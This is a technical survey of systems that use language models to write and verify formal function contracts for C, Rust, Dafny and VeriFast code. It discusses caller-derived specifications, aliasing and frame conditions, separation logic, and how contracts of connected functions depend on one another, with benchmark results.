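Many functions have no written requirement, but other functions call them. In *FM-AGENT*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) use these calls as evidence of what a function should do. Their system, FM-Agent, starts with the functions that nothing else calls and works down to the callees. The arguments a caller passes suggest the callee's precondition, and the code after the call suggests the postcondition. FM-Agent writes the contracts in ordinary language, then searches for bugs by reasoning and testing.

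The main example comes from a C compiler that Anthropic built with its coding agent Claude Code. The function `from_keyword` checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters. The letter `n` is not among them, so the function wrongly rejects `nullptr`, which became a keyword in the 2023 standard. When Claude Code wrote a contract from the function's own code, it included the faulty shortcut as a rule that the function returns nothing for words starting with a character outside those 16. The contract that FM-Agent derived from the function's callers requires the function to recognise the keywords of every C standard up to 2023. The code violates that contract, and a four-line test program using `nullptr` confirmed the bug.

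The callers probably explain only part of the result. A call to `from_keyword` shows that the compiler needs to recognise keywords, but not which words they are. FM-Agent also gives the model domain knowledge, which for a compiler includes the C standard, and the list of keywords presumably came from there. Ding and colleagues tested a version without caller-derived contracts, but it also lacked the step-by-step reasoning, so the test doesn't isolate the callers' contribution.

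The method works best in the middle of a program. Functions at the top have no callers, so FM-Agent relies on domain knowledge and their own code, which brings back the original problem. Even for functions lower down, the prompt still includes their code.

### Merging what several callers expect

If a function has n callers, each has its own expectation: caller i ensures Pᵢ before the call and needs Qᵢ after it. Ding and colleagues combine them as follows:

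P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ  and  Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

The merged precondition is reasonable, because the function must work for every caller, but the merged postcondition may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose one caller passes x > 0 and expects a positive result, while another passes 0 and expects 0. The merged contract accepts any x ≥ 0 and requires a result that is both positive and zero. No function that returns a result can satisfy this contract, even though one that returns x would satisfy both callers.

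The mistake is to separate each guarantee from the condition under which its caller needs it. A sound rule keeps them together:

P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ  and  Q = (P₁ ⇒ Q₁) ∧ … ∧ (Pₙ ⇒ Qₙ)

Here each Pᵢ refers to the values at the time of the call. For the two callers above, this gives:

```c
requires x > 0 || x == 0;
ensures  x > 0  ==> \result > 0;
ensures  x == 0 ==> \result == 0;
```

Caller i can still rely on Qᵢ, because it has established Pᵢ, which satisfies the merged precondition and, together with Pᵢ ⇒ Qᵢ, implies Qᵢ. The merged contract also places no unnecessary obligations on the function, because the function satisfies it exactly when it satisfies each caller's expectation separately.

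The rule still produces a contradiction if two callers really disagree. If the first caller could also pass 0 and still expected a positive result, no function could satisfy both callers at x = 0. A programmer would want to know about that, because at least one of the callers must be wrong.

Ding and colleagues present their formula as only the basic idea. In FM-Agent, a language model merges the expectations and may rephrase them to remove conflicts. A capable model might well write "positive for positive inputs, and zero for zero" without any formula. But the contracts are in ordinary language, so no solver checks that the merged version is consistent.

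Neither rule protects against a mistaken caller. If one function calls `abs` with `INT_MIN`, the merged precondition includes `INT_MIN`, and the caller's bug looks like a defect in `abs`. Callers also show only what the current program needs. If a function's only caller ignores the order of the results, the contract may leave that order unspecified, even if the programmer meant to guarantee it.

### Documentation, tests and reviewers

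Documentation can describe behaviour that the code lacks. *SpecProbe* (2025) gives the example of a Java method whose comment says that it consumes a quoted string, which implies that the reading position moves forward. One branch did not move it. The returned text looked right, so a check on the output alone would have missed the bug, but a postcondition based on the comment caught it. Richter and Wehrheim withheld the code and gave the model only the function's signature and description. One of the resulting contracts exposed an inconsistency in the benchmark's reference solution for approximating a square root.

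*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system that formalises such descriptions piece by piece. The model first writes the overall contract using helper conditions described only in words. It then defines these conditions one at a time, while a solver checks each partial contract against any available examples. In one task, a bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column of a grid, and the function must find a bomb position that clears every wall. The task's example is a grid with a single cell, whose position is given as (1, 1). If the model numbers the rows and columns from 0, the solver can reject this numbering before the model has defined what the bomb does.

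Even a few examples help considerably. With GPT-4.1-mini, Expecto produced acceptable contracts for 40 of 127 contest problems without examples and for 59 with three examples per problem. A contract was acceptable if it allowed every correct result in the tests and rejected more than half of the wrong ones.

Expecto did much worse with real documentation. Lee and Heo tested it on 501 Java methods linked to real bugs in Defects4J, giving it each method's comment and source code. Only 42 contracts accepted all the correct behaviour in the tests and caught the bug. Another 401 accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug. The test used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better, but a comment that doesn't mention the relevant behaviour gives any model little information to base a contract on.

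A model can also misread a comment. One of the methods computes binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose k items from n. According to its comment, 66 is the largest n for which every coefficient fits into Java's 64-bit integer type. Expecto's contract caught the bug in this method, and Lee and Heo consider the contract's precondition accurate. But the contract treats 66 as a limit on n and requires an exception for any larger n, even when the result would fit. For example, with n = 67 and k = 1, the correct result is 67.

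Tests are more precise than comments, but each covers only one case. They also tend not to catch contracts that follow the code too closely, because the code normally passes its tests. In the Dafny experiment by Faria and colleagues, the four contracts that differed from the experts' all matched the implementation. In one case, a comment required a non-empty array, but the code also handled empty arrays and the generated contract allowed them.

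Finally, the user can decide whether a specification is correct. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that nobody else can. But formal contracts are hard to read, and experts have labelled incomplete ones as strong. TiCoder asks easier questions. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their results differ, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. For a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" shows that the user doesn't want repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of correct judgements about generated code from 40% to 84%. The same kind of question could help choose between candidate contracts, although the study didn't test that.

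### What the code cannot reveal

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurs more than once. Suppose the code returns [1, 2, 3, 4], which is correct under the first reading but wrong under the second. A system that receives only the code cannot tell which reading the user intended, so any contract it writes will be wrong under one of them.

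A stronger model can make better guesses, but it cannot remove this limit. Most programmers who write such a function probably want to keep one copy, just as nearly everyone who writes `is_palindrome` wants to accept `aba`. Guessing works well when the intention is conventional but badly when the decision is arbitrary, such as whether a discount starts at 100 items or at 101, because both versions of the code look equally sensible.

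The same limit applies to preconditions. In the diamond task, the contract that GPT-5.5 wrote from the code alone allowed every n from 0 to 32,768, which is about the largest value the formula can handle without overflow. The task allowed only 1 to 100. The code shows which inputs it can process safely, but the range callers may use is someone's decision, which the programmer may never have written down.

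## Contracts for code that changes memory

A palindrome test returns a value without changing memory. In systems code, a C function often writes its results into memory that the caller points to and uses the return value only to report errors. A contract that describes only the return value of such a function leaves out most of what the function does.

### Two pointers to the same place

This C function separates the last digit of a number from the rest:

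```c
/*@ requires \valid(rest) && \valid(digit);
    assigns  *rest, *digit;
    ensures  *rest  == n / 10;
    ensures  *digit == n % 10; */
void split(int n, int *rest, int *digit) {
    *rest  = n / 10;
    *digit = n % 10;
}
```

For 47, `split` stores 4 at one address and 7 at the other. `\valid` means that the program may read and write at an address. A verifier will reject the contract because a caller may write `split(47, &x, &x)`. Both pointers then point to `x`, the 7 overwrites the 4, and the first postcondition is false. This is called aliasing, which means that two pointers point to the same or overlapping memory. The contract needs one more precondition, `requires \separated(rest, digit)`, which states that the two locations do not overlap.

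Some functions that take two pointers don't need them to be distinct. The WP manual (Frama-C, 2016) gives a contract for a swap function that requires both pointers to be valid and guarantees that each location ends up with the other's old value. If the pointers are equal, the swap leaves the value unchanged, which still satisfies the contract. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue, 2026) calls swapping a variable with itself ill-defined and would require distinct locations. That precondition is stronger than necessary for the usual swap with a temporary variable, and a selection sort would violate it whenever it swapped an element with itself.

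The Rust compiler rejects a call like `split(47, &mut x, &mut x)` in ordinary code, because a mutable reference gives exclusive access to the memory while the reference is in use. A Verus contract for such a function therefore needs no separation clause, but it must still state what values the function leaves in memory. Rust code marked `unsafe` can use raw pointers, which don't guarantee exclusive access.

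### What a call leaves unchanged

Suppose a program has a global variable `total` that holds 5, and a caller of `split` relies on it staying 5. The postconditions of `split` don't mention `total`, and they can't list everything the function leaves unchanged, because whoever writes the contract doesn't know what other memory the program will use. A frame condition solves this problem, known as the frame problem, by listing what may change.

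CPROVER's *Assigns Clauses*, a manual page for the C verifier CBMC, explains how the verifier uses a function's `assigns` clause at a call to that function. It gives every location in the clause an arbitrary value and leaves the rest of memory unchanged. The postconditions then restrict those values. This is sound only if the function never writes anywhere else, so the verifier has to check that too. If a contract has no `assigns` clause, CBMC assumes the function changes nothing, while Frama-C issues a warning.

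Aliasing still matters when a function has a frame condition. The clause `assigns *rest` allows a change to `total` if the caller passes `&total` as `rest`. Likewise, a function that fills an array may change `buf[0..len-1]`, a region whose position and size depend on the arguments. A frame that depends on the program's state is called a dynamic frame.

### A full proof without the separation condition

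Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, show how easily a generated contract can miss an aliasing problem. Their example, slightly shortened here, adds the first two elements of an array and stores the sum where `eaten` points:

```c
int parse_value(const uint16_t *buf, uint16_t len, uint16_t *eaten) {
    if (len < 2 || !buf || !eaten) return -1;
    *eaten  = buf[0];
    *eaten += buf[1];
    return 0;
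}
```

An earlier tool, Preguss, generated a contract that required valid pointers and allowed only `*eaten` to change. Frama-C fully proved it. But suppose `buf` contains 3 and 5, and the caller passes `&buf[1]` as `eaten`. The first assignment replaces the 5 with 3, and the second adds 3 to 3. The result is 6 instead of 8, although the call meets every precondition.

The proof also covers this call, so the contract's postcondition cannot have specified the sum of the two original elements. If it had, the proof would have failed and revealed the aliasing. A weak postcondition can therefore hide a missing precondition.

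Zhou and colleagues want the contract to include these clauses:

```c
requires \separated(buf + (0..len-1), eaten);
assigns  *eaten \from buf[0..len-1], len;
```

The `\from` part lists the inputs that may influence the new value. It rules out dependence on other inputs, such as an unlisted global variable, but doesn't specify how to compute the result. A function that stored `2 * buf[0]` would satisfy it.

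The separation clause is stronger than `parse_value` needs, because the error occurs only when `eaten` points to `buf[1]`. If `eaten` points to `buf[0]`, the result is still 8, and in a longer array `buf[2]` is also safe. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts may exclude some valid calls. But callers get a simple condition that is usually easy to meet.

### How AutoFraming generates frames

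AutoFraming, from the same researchers as AutoACSL, extracts the frame from the code before the model writes anything. It builds a graph that combines the program's syntax, its possible execution paths and the flow of data between statements. It then uses this graph to determine which memory the function reads and writes through each pointer, and which inputs influence each write.

Fixed rules then turn these facts into clauses. AutoFraming requires two pointers to be separate if they have compatible types, the function writes through one of them, and the other either supplies data for a write or is also written through. In `parse_value`, data from `buf` flows into `*eaten`, so the rule applies. The same rule would give the swap function a separation clause it doesn't need. AutoFraming also writes an `assigns` clause for each location the function changes. The clause's `\from` part includes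 indirect influences, such as a flag that determines which of two constants the function stores.

The model writes the rest of the contract and any loop invariants, then repairs them using feedback from Frama-C. AutoFraming rejects any revision that removes or weakens one of the prepared clauses. Each revision must also yield a new proof and keep all earlier ones.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported results for 84 functions from nine real C programs, including parts of embedded operating systems and a certificate parser, and for 51 small teaching examples. They counted a frame as error-free if Frama-C reported no missing or incomplete `assigns` clause, WP proved that the function changes only the listed memory, and EVA found no mismatch in the dependencies.

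| System | Real functions (of 84) | Teaching examples (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | – | 23 |
| Preguss | 28 | 41 |
| AutoFraming with GPT-5.2 | 77 | 48 |
| AutoFraming with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 49 |

The comparison favours AutoFraming because the test scores the clauses that AutoFraming was built to write. Of Preguss's 56 failures on the real functions, 51 were missing or incomplete clauses. The test counts a missing `\separated` clause as an error only if the omission makes another check fail, so these numbers don't show how often the generated contracts would prevent a call like the one that returned 6.

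The fixed rules account for most of the improvement. With only Frama-C's feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced error-free frames for 53 of the 84 functions. Adding the extracted facts to its prompt raised this to 54, and having AutoFraming write the clauses raised it to 78. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one might make better use of the facts on its own.

Letting the model rewrite prepared clauses can also do harm. For a function that fills a 16-byte array, the analysis produced the single region `iv[0..15]`. GPT-5.2 split it into four pieces to match the four write statements in the code, and the proof timed out.

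### Separation logic

The 84 functions exclude any whose contract needs a recursive definition written by the user. Linked lists typically need one, because their elements can be anywhere in memory, each with a pointer to the next, so no range like `buf[0..len-1]` covers them. Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic, is designed for such structures. In this logic, the contract of `split` for the input 47 is:

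{rest ↦ a ∗ digit ↦ b} split(47, rest, digit) {rest ↦ 4 ∗ digit ↦ 7}

The formula rest ↦ a means that the memory at address `rest` contains the value a. It also expresses ownership, the right to access that memory. The symbol ∗ means that the formulas on both sides hold, each in a separate part of memory. If `rest` and `digit` were equal, both formulas would refer to the same memory, so the precondition would be false. The contract therefore rules out aliasing without an extra clause.

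It needs no `assigns` clause either. A function may access only memory that it owns, so a verifier can add any separate memory to both sides of the contract:

{rest ↦ a ∗ digit ↦ b ∗ total ↦ 5} split(47, rest, digit) {rest ↦ 4 ∗ digit ↦ 7 ∗ total ↦ 5}

This step, the frame rule, tells the caller that `total` is still 5. A linked list can be defined in the same notation, where 0 is the null pointer:

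list(p) = (p = 0) or, for some v and n, (p.val ↦ v ∗ p.next ↦ n ∗ list(n))

Because ∗ gives each element its own memory, the list cannot loop back on itself.

VeriFast, a verifier for C, Java and Rust, uses this logic. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* gives the example of a function that appends a value to a linked list. The function's two-line contract requires a list without cycles and guarantees that the function returns one. A function that returned the old list unchanged would satisfy it too. Even for this weak contract, the proof takes 34 more lines of annotations for 16 lines of code. VeriFast doesn't reliably expand a recursive definition like `list` on its own, so someone has to write an `open` statement wherever the proof needs the definition's contents and a `close` statement to fold them up again. The proof also needs a loop invariant that divides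 the list into the part already passed, the current element and the remainder, as well as a lemma that joins two parts of a list.

### What the VeriFast results measure

The June 2026 study used 303 functions from 60 C programs. Fifty came from VeriFast's collection, and the researchers wrote the other ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each had one attempt at every function with each of three kinds of input, which gave 2,727 outputs. VeriFast accepted 855 (31.4%).

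| What the model received with the code | Verification rate |
|---|---|
| A description of the behaviour in English | 24.6% |
| A formal contract for the behaviour | 29.5% |
| The same contract with extra details that the proof needs, such as limits on integers | 39.9% |

In the lower two rows, the model already has a contract, so the rates mostly measure its ability to write proof annotations. They also partly measure its ability to write contracts, because a model that received a contract without a needed limit on an integer had to add that limit as a precondition. The models wrote the contract themselves only in the top row, and even there they had the English description of what it should contain.

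The researchers separately assessed the contracts by reading them. Of the 909 contracts written from English descriptions, they judged 71% equivalent to the description, 11% stronger and 13% weaker, while the rest differed in other ways. At least 46% of these outputs therefore had an equivalent contract but failed verification. These judgements are somewhat uncertain because the English was often ambiguous and the reviewers initially disagreed on many cases.

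The researchers also repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Almost half involved `open`, `close` and similar proof statements, 23% involved contracts and the definitions they use, and a fifth involved lemmas. VeriFast has an option that inserts some `open` and `close` statements automatically, and it could have fixed 39.4% of the errors in those statements.

Verification rates also depended on the kind of code. They were 51.2% for functions with simple memory operations, 30.9% for those that needed recursive definitions, 12.3% for concurrent functions and 11.4% for functions with loops. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 21% on both concurrent functions and functions with loops. Two thirds of the runs included the contract, so these low rates mainly reflect how well models write proofs, not contracts.

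The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had no chance to correct their errors. Models have since become much better at writing proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to thirty tries per statement and showed it the prover's error messages after each failure. In July 2026, they reported that it had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for separation logic, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. Human proofs of these lemmas were already public, but the model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean. Experts had written all the statements, though, so this progress doesn't extend to writing contracts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, also left the proofs to agents but were heavily involved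 in designing the specifications.

### Contracts without loop invariants

If proof annotations cause most of the failures, one option is to generate and check the contract without them. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation and Validation of Memory-Aware Formal Function Specifications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) does this for C functions. Its system generates no loop invariants, because these are complex and a contract can be useful without them. It starts from a problem description and a function signature, so there is no code to verify yet.

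Like COINS, the system checks a contract against examples with known results. COINS tries to prove that the contract allows the right result. This system instead tries to prove that the contract excludes it, and rejects the contract if the proof succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found that this method rejected wrong contracts that language models acting as judges often accepted.

However, a contract whose only flaw is that it's too weak still passes, because it doesn't rule out any correct results. Zhang and colleagues also removed input limits, such as 0 ≤ n ≤ 200, from the problem descriptions, so their benchmark doesn't test whether a model includes such limits in its preconditions.

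Tests can also replace invariants when the code already exists. Suresh and colleagues turn contracts into runtime checks and run them on many automatically generated inputs. In one experiment on a large C++ library, 554 contracts passed with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Only 65 used separation logic, and 13 combined it with statements about whole collections. The system had difficulty finding the strongest contract for functions that needed this combination. Some contracts that passed are also doubtful. One, for a function that prints a value, states that the printed characters are stored one after another from the address of the output stream. Read literally, this is wrong, because a C++ stream object doesn't store its text that way.

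Models do better when the contract only has to state which memory a function uses. *CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026) generates such contracts from C source code and writes them in CN, a notation based on separation logic. For a function that sets n array elements to 7, the contract must specify ownership of elements 0 to n − 1 but can omit the value 7. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) succeeded on 30 of 31 functions, most of them shorter than 50 lines. CN checked each contract with 100 generated memory states, and Byrnes and Dodds then confirmed by hand that o3's contracts were correct.

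These tests can't detect a contract that requires more memory than the function uses. If the contract for the array function required an array of 2n elements, every test would pass, because CN would generate arrays of that size. But a caller with an array of n elements could not meet the precondition. CNnotator therefore gives the model the whole program, including the calls to the function.

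## How contracts of connected functions depend on one another

When a verifier checks a function, it uses only the contracts of the functions that it calls. A callee's contract can therefore be proved correct and still guarantee too little for the caller's proof to succeed. The verifier then reports an error in the caller, even though the caller does not need to be fixed.

### A failed proof far from its cause

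Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of 1001 LoC*, explain this with a small C program. In the version below, `id` has a weak contract:

```c
//@ ensures x >= 0 ==> \result >= 0;
int id(int x) { return x; }

int one(void) {
    int y = id(1);
    return 1 / y;
}

int zero(void) { return id(0); }
```

The postcondition of `id` is true, and a verifier proves it easily. In `one`, the verifier has to show that `y` is not 0 before the division. The contract of `id` guarantees only that `y` is at least 0, so the proof fails. But the program never divides by zero, because `id(1)` returns 1.

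A system that works only on the function with the failed proof can't fix this. `one` has no parameters, so a precondition has nothing to restrict, and an added assertion that `y` is not 0 would fail for the same reason as the original check. The contract of `id` has to change. Wang and colleagues consider three postconditions that a model might write for it:

- `\result != 0` would be enough for `one`, but it is false because `id(0)` returns 0.
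- `x != 0 ==> \result != 0` is true and enough for `one`, but not for a caller that needs `id(5)` to be 5.
- `\result == x` is true and enough for every caller.

A model might also add the precondition `x != 0` to `id` because of the division. The verifier can then prove `\result != 0`, and `one` verifies. But the proof of `zero` fails, although `id` handles 0 correctly. A system can't delete every precondition that causes such a failure, because some, like the one that keeps `INT_MIN` out of `abs`, prevent real errors.

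In a longer chain of calls, one weak contract can lead to others. Suppose `one` calls a function `wrap`, which returns `id(x)`. A model may write the correct postcondition for `wrap`, `\result == x`, but the verifier can't prove it from the weak contract of `id`. A system that deletes unproved clauses, as AutoSpec does, then removes this true postcondition and leaves `wrap` with a weak contract too. The proof still fails at the division, which is now two calls away from the cause.

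### DafnyComp, a benchmark from 2025

Models in 2025 did very badly when they had to write all the contracts of a connected program at once. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2025) introduced DafnyComp, a set of 300 Dafny programs. Each program has a chain of two to five functions, in which each function's output is the next one's input. The functions came from Python programming exercises. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into Dafny with contracts, and the researchers kept only the programs that Dafny verified. They then removed the contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones.

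The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs within eight attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 3.3% and GPT-4o 0.3%. On two older benchmarks of single functions, the verification rates were 58% and 68%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models could not reason across functions. They attribute 39% of the failures to fragile contracts, such as one whose postcondition is slightly too weak to establish the next function's precondition.

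The comparison with single functions probably exaggerates the effect of the connections, because a program with several functions fails if any one of its contracts fails. DafnyComp's programs have 3.2 functions on average. A model that had an independent 58% chance of success on each function would succeed on about 17% of such programs (0.58³·² ≈ 0.17). The paper's overall rate for DafnyComp is 3.7%, which corresponds to about 36% per function. Part of the drop may also come from the functions themselves, which are harder. Xu and colleagues chose exercises with many branches and loops, and the programs need 3.5 times as many annotations as those in one of the older benchmarks.

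In the version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added 100 programs whose calls do not form a simple chain. On the chained programs, the strongest model in that version reached 2% within eight attempts.

These scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. OpenAI's o4-mini, which stayed below 1% on DafnyComp, also proved only 17% of the tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (December 2025), a benchmark of proofs about Rust systems code. The best model there proved 94% with the same simple agent. Those tasks test proof writing rather than contract writing, but they show that models from the same year could differ widely.

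### Callees first or callers first

A callee's postcondition has to fit between the callee's code and the needs of its callers. Let B describe the results that the code produces, Q the postcondition, and N what the callers need to know. All the proofs can succeed only if

B ⇒ Q  and  Q ⇒ N

Let B be what the callee's body guarantees, Q its postcondition, and N what its callers need. The verifier checks B ⇒ Q when it verifies the callee and Q ⇒ N when it verifies the callers. For the callee `id`, B is r = x, where x is the argument and r is the result. Its caller `one` needs r ≠ 0 when x = 1. The postcondition `x >= 0 ==> \result >= 0` follows from B but is too weak to imply N. The postcondition `\result != 0` implies N but does not follow from B, because it is false when x = 0. If B does not imply N, no postcondition can pass both checks, and either the callee has a bug or a caller expects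 too much.

Most systems write contracts for callees before their callers. The verifier can then check each contract immediately, and the model's input can be limited to one function and the contracts of its callees, however large the program is. But the system has to choose a callee's contract before it has analyzed the callers. It can write a complete contract, which takes more work and is harder to prove, or a weaker one that may not be enough to verify the callers.

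Working from the callers downward has the opposite drawback. The system begins with a property of the whole program and derives what each callee must guarantee. The contracts can be short, because they cover only what this property requires, but the code may not satisfy them. They may also be useless to a later caller with other needs. (FM-Agent also starts with the callers, but uses them as evidence of what a function is meant to do.)

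Neither order is possible when functions call each other in a cycle:

```c
int is_even(unsigned n) { return n == 0 ? 1 : is_odd(n - 1); }
int is_odd(unsigned n)  { return n == 0 ? 0 : is_even(n - 1); }
```

`is_even` and `is_odd` call each other, so the proof of each needs the other's contract. The usual solution is to write both contracts together and let the verifier assume each one while it proves the other. This is sound for partial correctness, even though it looks circular. If a run terminates, its innermost call makes no further calls, so the contract holds there without any assumption. It then holds for that call's caller, and so on outward. Total correctness also requires a proof of termination, which works here because `n` decreases with every call.

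SpecSyn, one of the systems below, applies this idea to whole programs. It builds a graph of which functions, types and global variables depend on which others, and treats everything on a common cycle as one unit. Tarjan's algorithm finds these units and lists each one after the units it depends on.

### Starting from possible runtime errors

Preguss, the system that Wang and colleagues built, also works from callees to callers, but it can go back one step when a caller needs more. It uses possible runtime errors to decide which clauses to write:

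1. Two analysis tools in Frama-C find operations that might cause a runtime error, such as a division or an array access, and insert an assertion that rules the error out.
2. Preguss creates a unit of work for each of these assertions and for each function call, where the callee's precondition must hold. A unit contains the function with the assertion or call, plus its direct callees.
3. If the verifier can't prove the assertion, the model receives the unproved formula. It may add preconditions and loop invariants to the function and postconditions to the direct callees.
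4. Preguss deletes any new postcondition or invariant that the verifier can't prove, and checks new preconditions later, at the calls. If an assertion remains unproved, Preguss puts it on a list for a person to review.

The model first tries to guard the division in `one` with a precondition, which fails because `one` has no parameter to restrict. It then adds the postcondition `\result == x` to `id`, and the proof succeeds. Preguss does not let the model add preconditions to callees, so the model can't add `requires x != 0` to `id` just because `one` divides by the result.

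The step back reaches only direct callees, so this design would probably not repair the chain through `wrap`. The unit for the division would contain `one` and `wrap` but not `id`, so the model could not strengthen the contract of `id` to support the right postcondition for `wrap`, and the verifier would reject that postcondition. Preguss also can't handle recursion, partly because Frama-C's WP has limited support for it. SpecSyn also depends on WP, so its treatment of cycles sets the order of work but doesn't guarantee that the proof will succeed.

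In December 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that Preguss, using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May of that year, proved the absence of runtime errors in 79.7% of runs on 51 programs averaging 17 lines. AutoSpec with the same model did so in 32.7%. For real programs of more than a thousand lines, they report that Preguss reduced the human effort of verification by 81% to 89%. A person still has to review the unproved assertions. An assertion may be unproved because the program has a real error, because the solver couldn't prove a true statement, or because a precondition is too strict.

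Preguss adds a postcondition only when it helps rule out a runtime error. If `one` returned `y` without dividing, `id` would keep an empty contract.

### Strengthening callees in advance

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tries to make a callee's contract strong before any caller needs it. For each unit, a model first writes a plain-language plan that accounts for the target properties and the unit's dependencies. It then writes clauses for one function or loop at a time and revises those that Frama-C rejects.

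Once the clauses verify, SpecSyn makes mutants of the unit with 153 kinds of change. It compiles them and discards any whose machine code is identical to the original's, because they behave the same. If fewer than 75% of the remaining mutants fail verification, SpecSyn shows the model one that passed and requires it to write a clause that excludes that mutant. For `id`, a mutant that always returns 0 would satisfy the weak contract. A model shown this mutant would probably write `\result == x`, even if no caller needed that clause yet.

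The main test used 50 C programs from 14 repositories. The programs average 456 lines, and seven have more than 1,000. Three doctoral students wrote most of the reference contracts, and the rest came from earlier work. With GPT-5 (August 2025), SpecSyn reached a precision of 96.7% and a recall of 75.9%. Without the mutants, precision fell to 85.3% and recall to 63.3%.

Processing the whole program at once instead of unit by unit lowered performance even more, to a precision of 77.3% and a recall of 60.2%. In the *LiveFMBench* experiments, by contrast, splitting programs made several newer models perform worse. Program size may explain the difference, since a model can easily keep track of a short program, but here it would have to handle hundreds of lines.

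Ma and colleagues also tested whether the contracts were strong enough to prove target properties, which people or analysis tools had inserted into the code as assertions. SpecSyn proved 1,022 of the 1,421 properties. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, proved 883 with GPT-5, and Preguss proved 510. Ma and colleagues do not name the model that SpecSyn used for this test.

| Kind of target | Targets | Preguss | Codex | SpecSyn |
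|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour, in three source files | 608 | 85 | 475 | 560 |
| No runtime errors, in three larger programs | 544 | 337 | 287 | 324 |
| Assertions in short programs, mostly with loops | 269 | 88 | 121 | 138 |

SpecSyn did no better than Preguss on runtime errors, which Preguss specialises in. The overall difference comes mainly from targets about correct behaviour, where callers need to know what a callee returns. The students wrote those targets from documentation and tests and confirmed beforehand that Frama-C could prove each one, so the 92% success rate applies to properties already known to be provable.

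### Working down from the program's assertion

*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works from callers to callees. It starts with an assertion in a C program's main function, and a model proposes contracts for the other functions that should be enough to prove the assertion. The verifier ESBMC then runs a system check, in which it replaces every call with the callee's contract and tries to prove the assertion. It also runs function checks, in which it tries to prove that each function satisfies its own contract.

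These checks correspond to Q ⇒ N and B ⇒ Q, so the model has to strengthen a contract if the system check fails and weaken one if a function check fails. ConVer allows five rounds of this and removes postcondition clauses from functions that make no progress. It then allows five more rounds, in which the model also receives a record of the examples that earlier contracts handled correctly or incorrectly. For functions with many loops or recursion, ConVer can start with loose contracts and replace them with precise ones later.

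The May 2026 results come from three fairly small or inexpensive models, with one run per program. The table shows how many programs ConVer verified.

| Programs | Total | Qwen3.5-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frama-C exercises, mostly under 100 lines | 45 | 40 | 37 | 43 |
| Simplified C versions of concurrent models | 17 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Functions from an X.509 certificate parser | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
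| Programs with difficult loops or recursion | 11 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Full C translations of concurrent models, 1,998 to 4,328 lines | 24 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

Most of the exercises needed at most one round of refinement. ESBMC verified ten of the 24 longest programs without contracts, and contracts allowed it to verify one to five more, depending on the model. Pirzada and colleagues conclude from these 24 programs that contract quality, rather than the solver, limits the system. That is plausible, but GPT-OSS did best on these programs and worst on the parser functions, and differences of one or two programs in a single run may be due to chance.

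In each configuration, four or five programs passed the system check but had at least one function whose contract was too strong for its code, a failure one would expect from this order of work. These functions contained many loops, and five rounds were not enough to find a weaker contract that still proved the assertion.

ConVer's proofs also cover less than the word "verified" may suggest. ESBMC explores loops only up to a limit, and the researchers reduced the sizes of some inputs, for example to at most eight elements in one program. ESBMC also doesn't support frame conditions for memory behind a pointer, so ConVer removes them before the check. Pirzada and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, nothing verifies which memory a function changes through its pointer parameters.

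### Reopening earlier contracts

SpecAgent, from October 2026, can revisit any contract it has already written. Ma and colleagues designed it because SpecSyn and similar systems usually treat a contract as finished once it passes the verifier, so when a caller's proof later fails, they keep rewriting the caller's annotations. SpecAgent divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools.

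The planning agent receives a list of the program's functions, calls and loops extracted by a parser. It reads the code and writes a plan in ordinary language that specifies which functions and loops need annotations, what the annotations should guarantee, how they depend on one another, and in what order to write them.

The generation agent writes the contracts and loop invariants in ACSL and may not change the code. To help with the notation, SpecAgent retrieves up to three annotated functions from a collection of 184, which come from an ACSL tutorial. It represents each function as a string of 32 bits, of which 27 record features such as a pointer parameter, a nested loop or a write to memory. It first discards examples with a different kind of loop or return type, then ranks the rest by similarity:

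similarity = features that both functions have / features that at least one has

If two functions share six features and each has one that the other lacks, their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. This measure is based only on the structure of the code, so a function that sums an array may serve as an example for a function that finds the maximum of one.

If Frama-C can't prove everything, the repair agent receives a report of each failure's source line, caller and callee. It can run the verifier again or use EVA for more evidence. It then decides which annotation caused the failure, even if that annotation belongs to another function. In the `wrap` example, it could trace the failed division back to `id`, strengthen the contract of `id`, and then restore the right postcondition for `wrap`.

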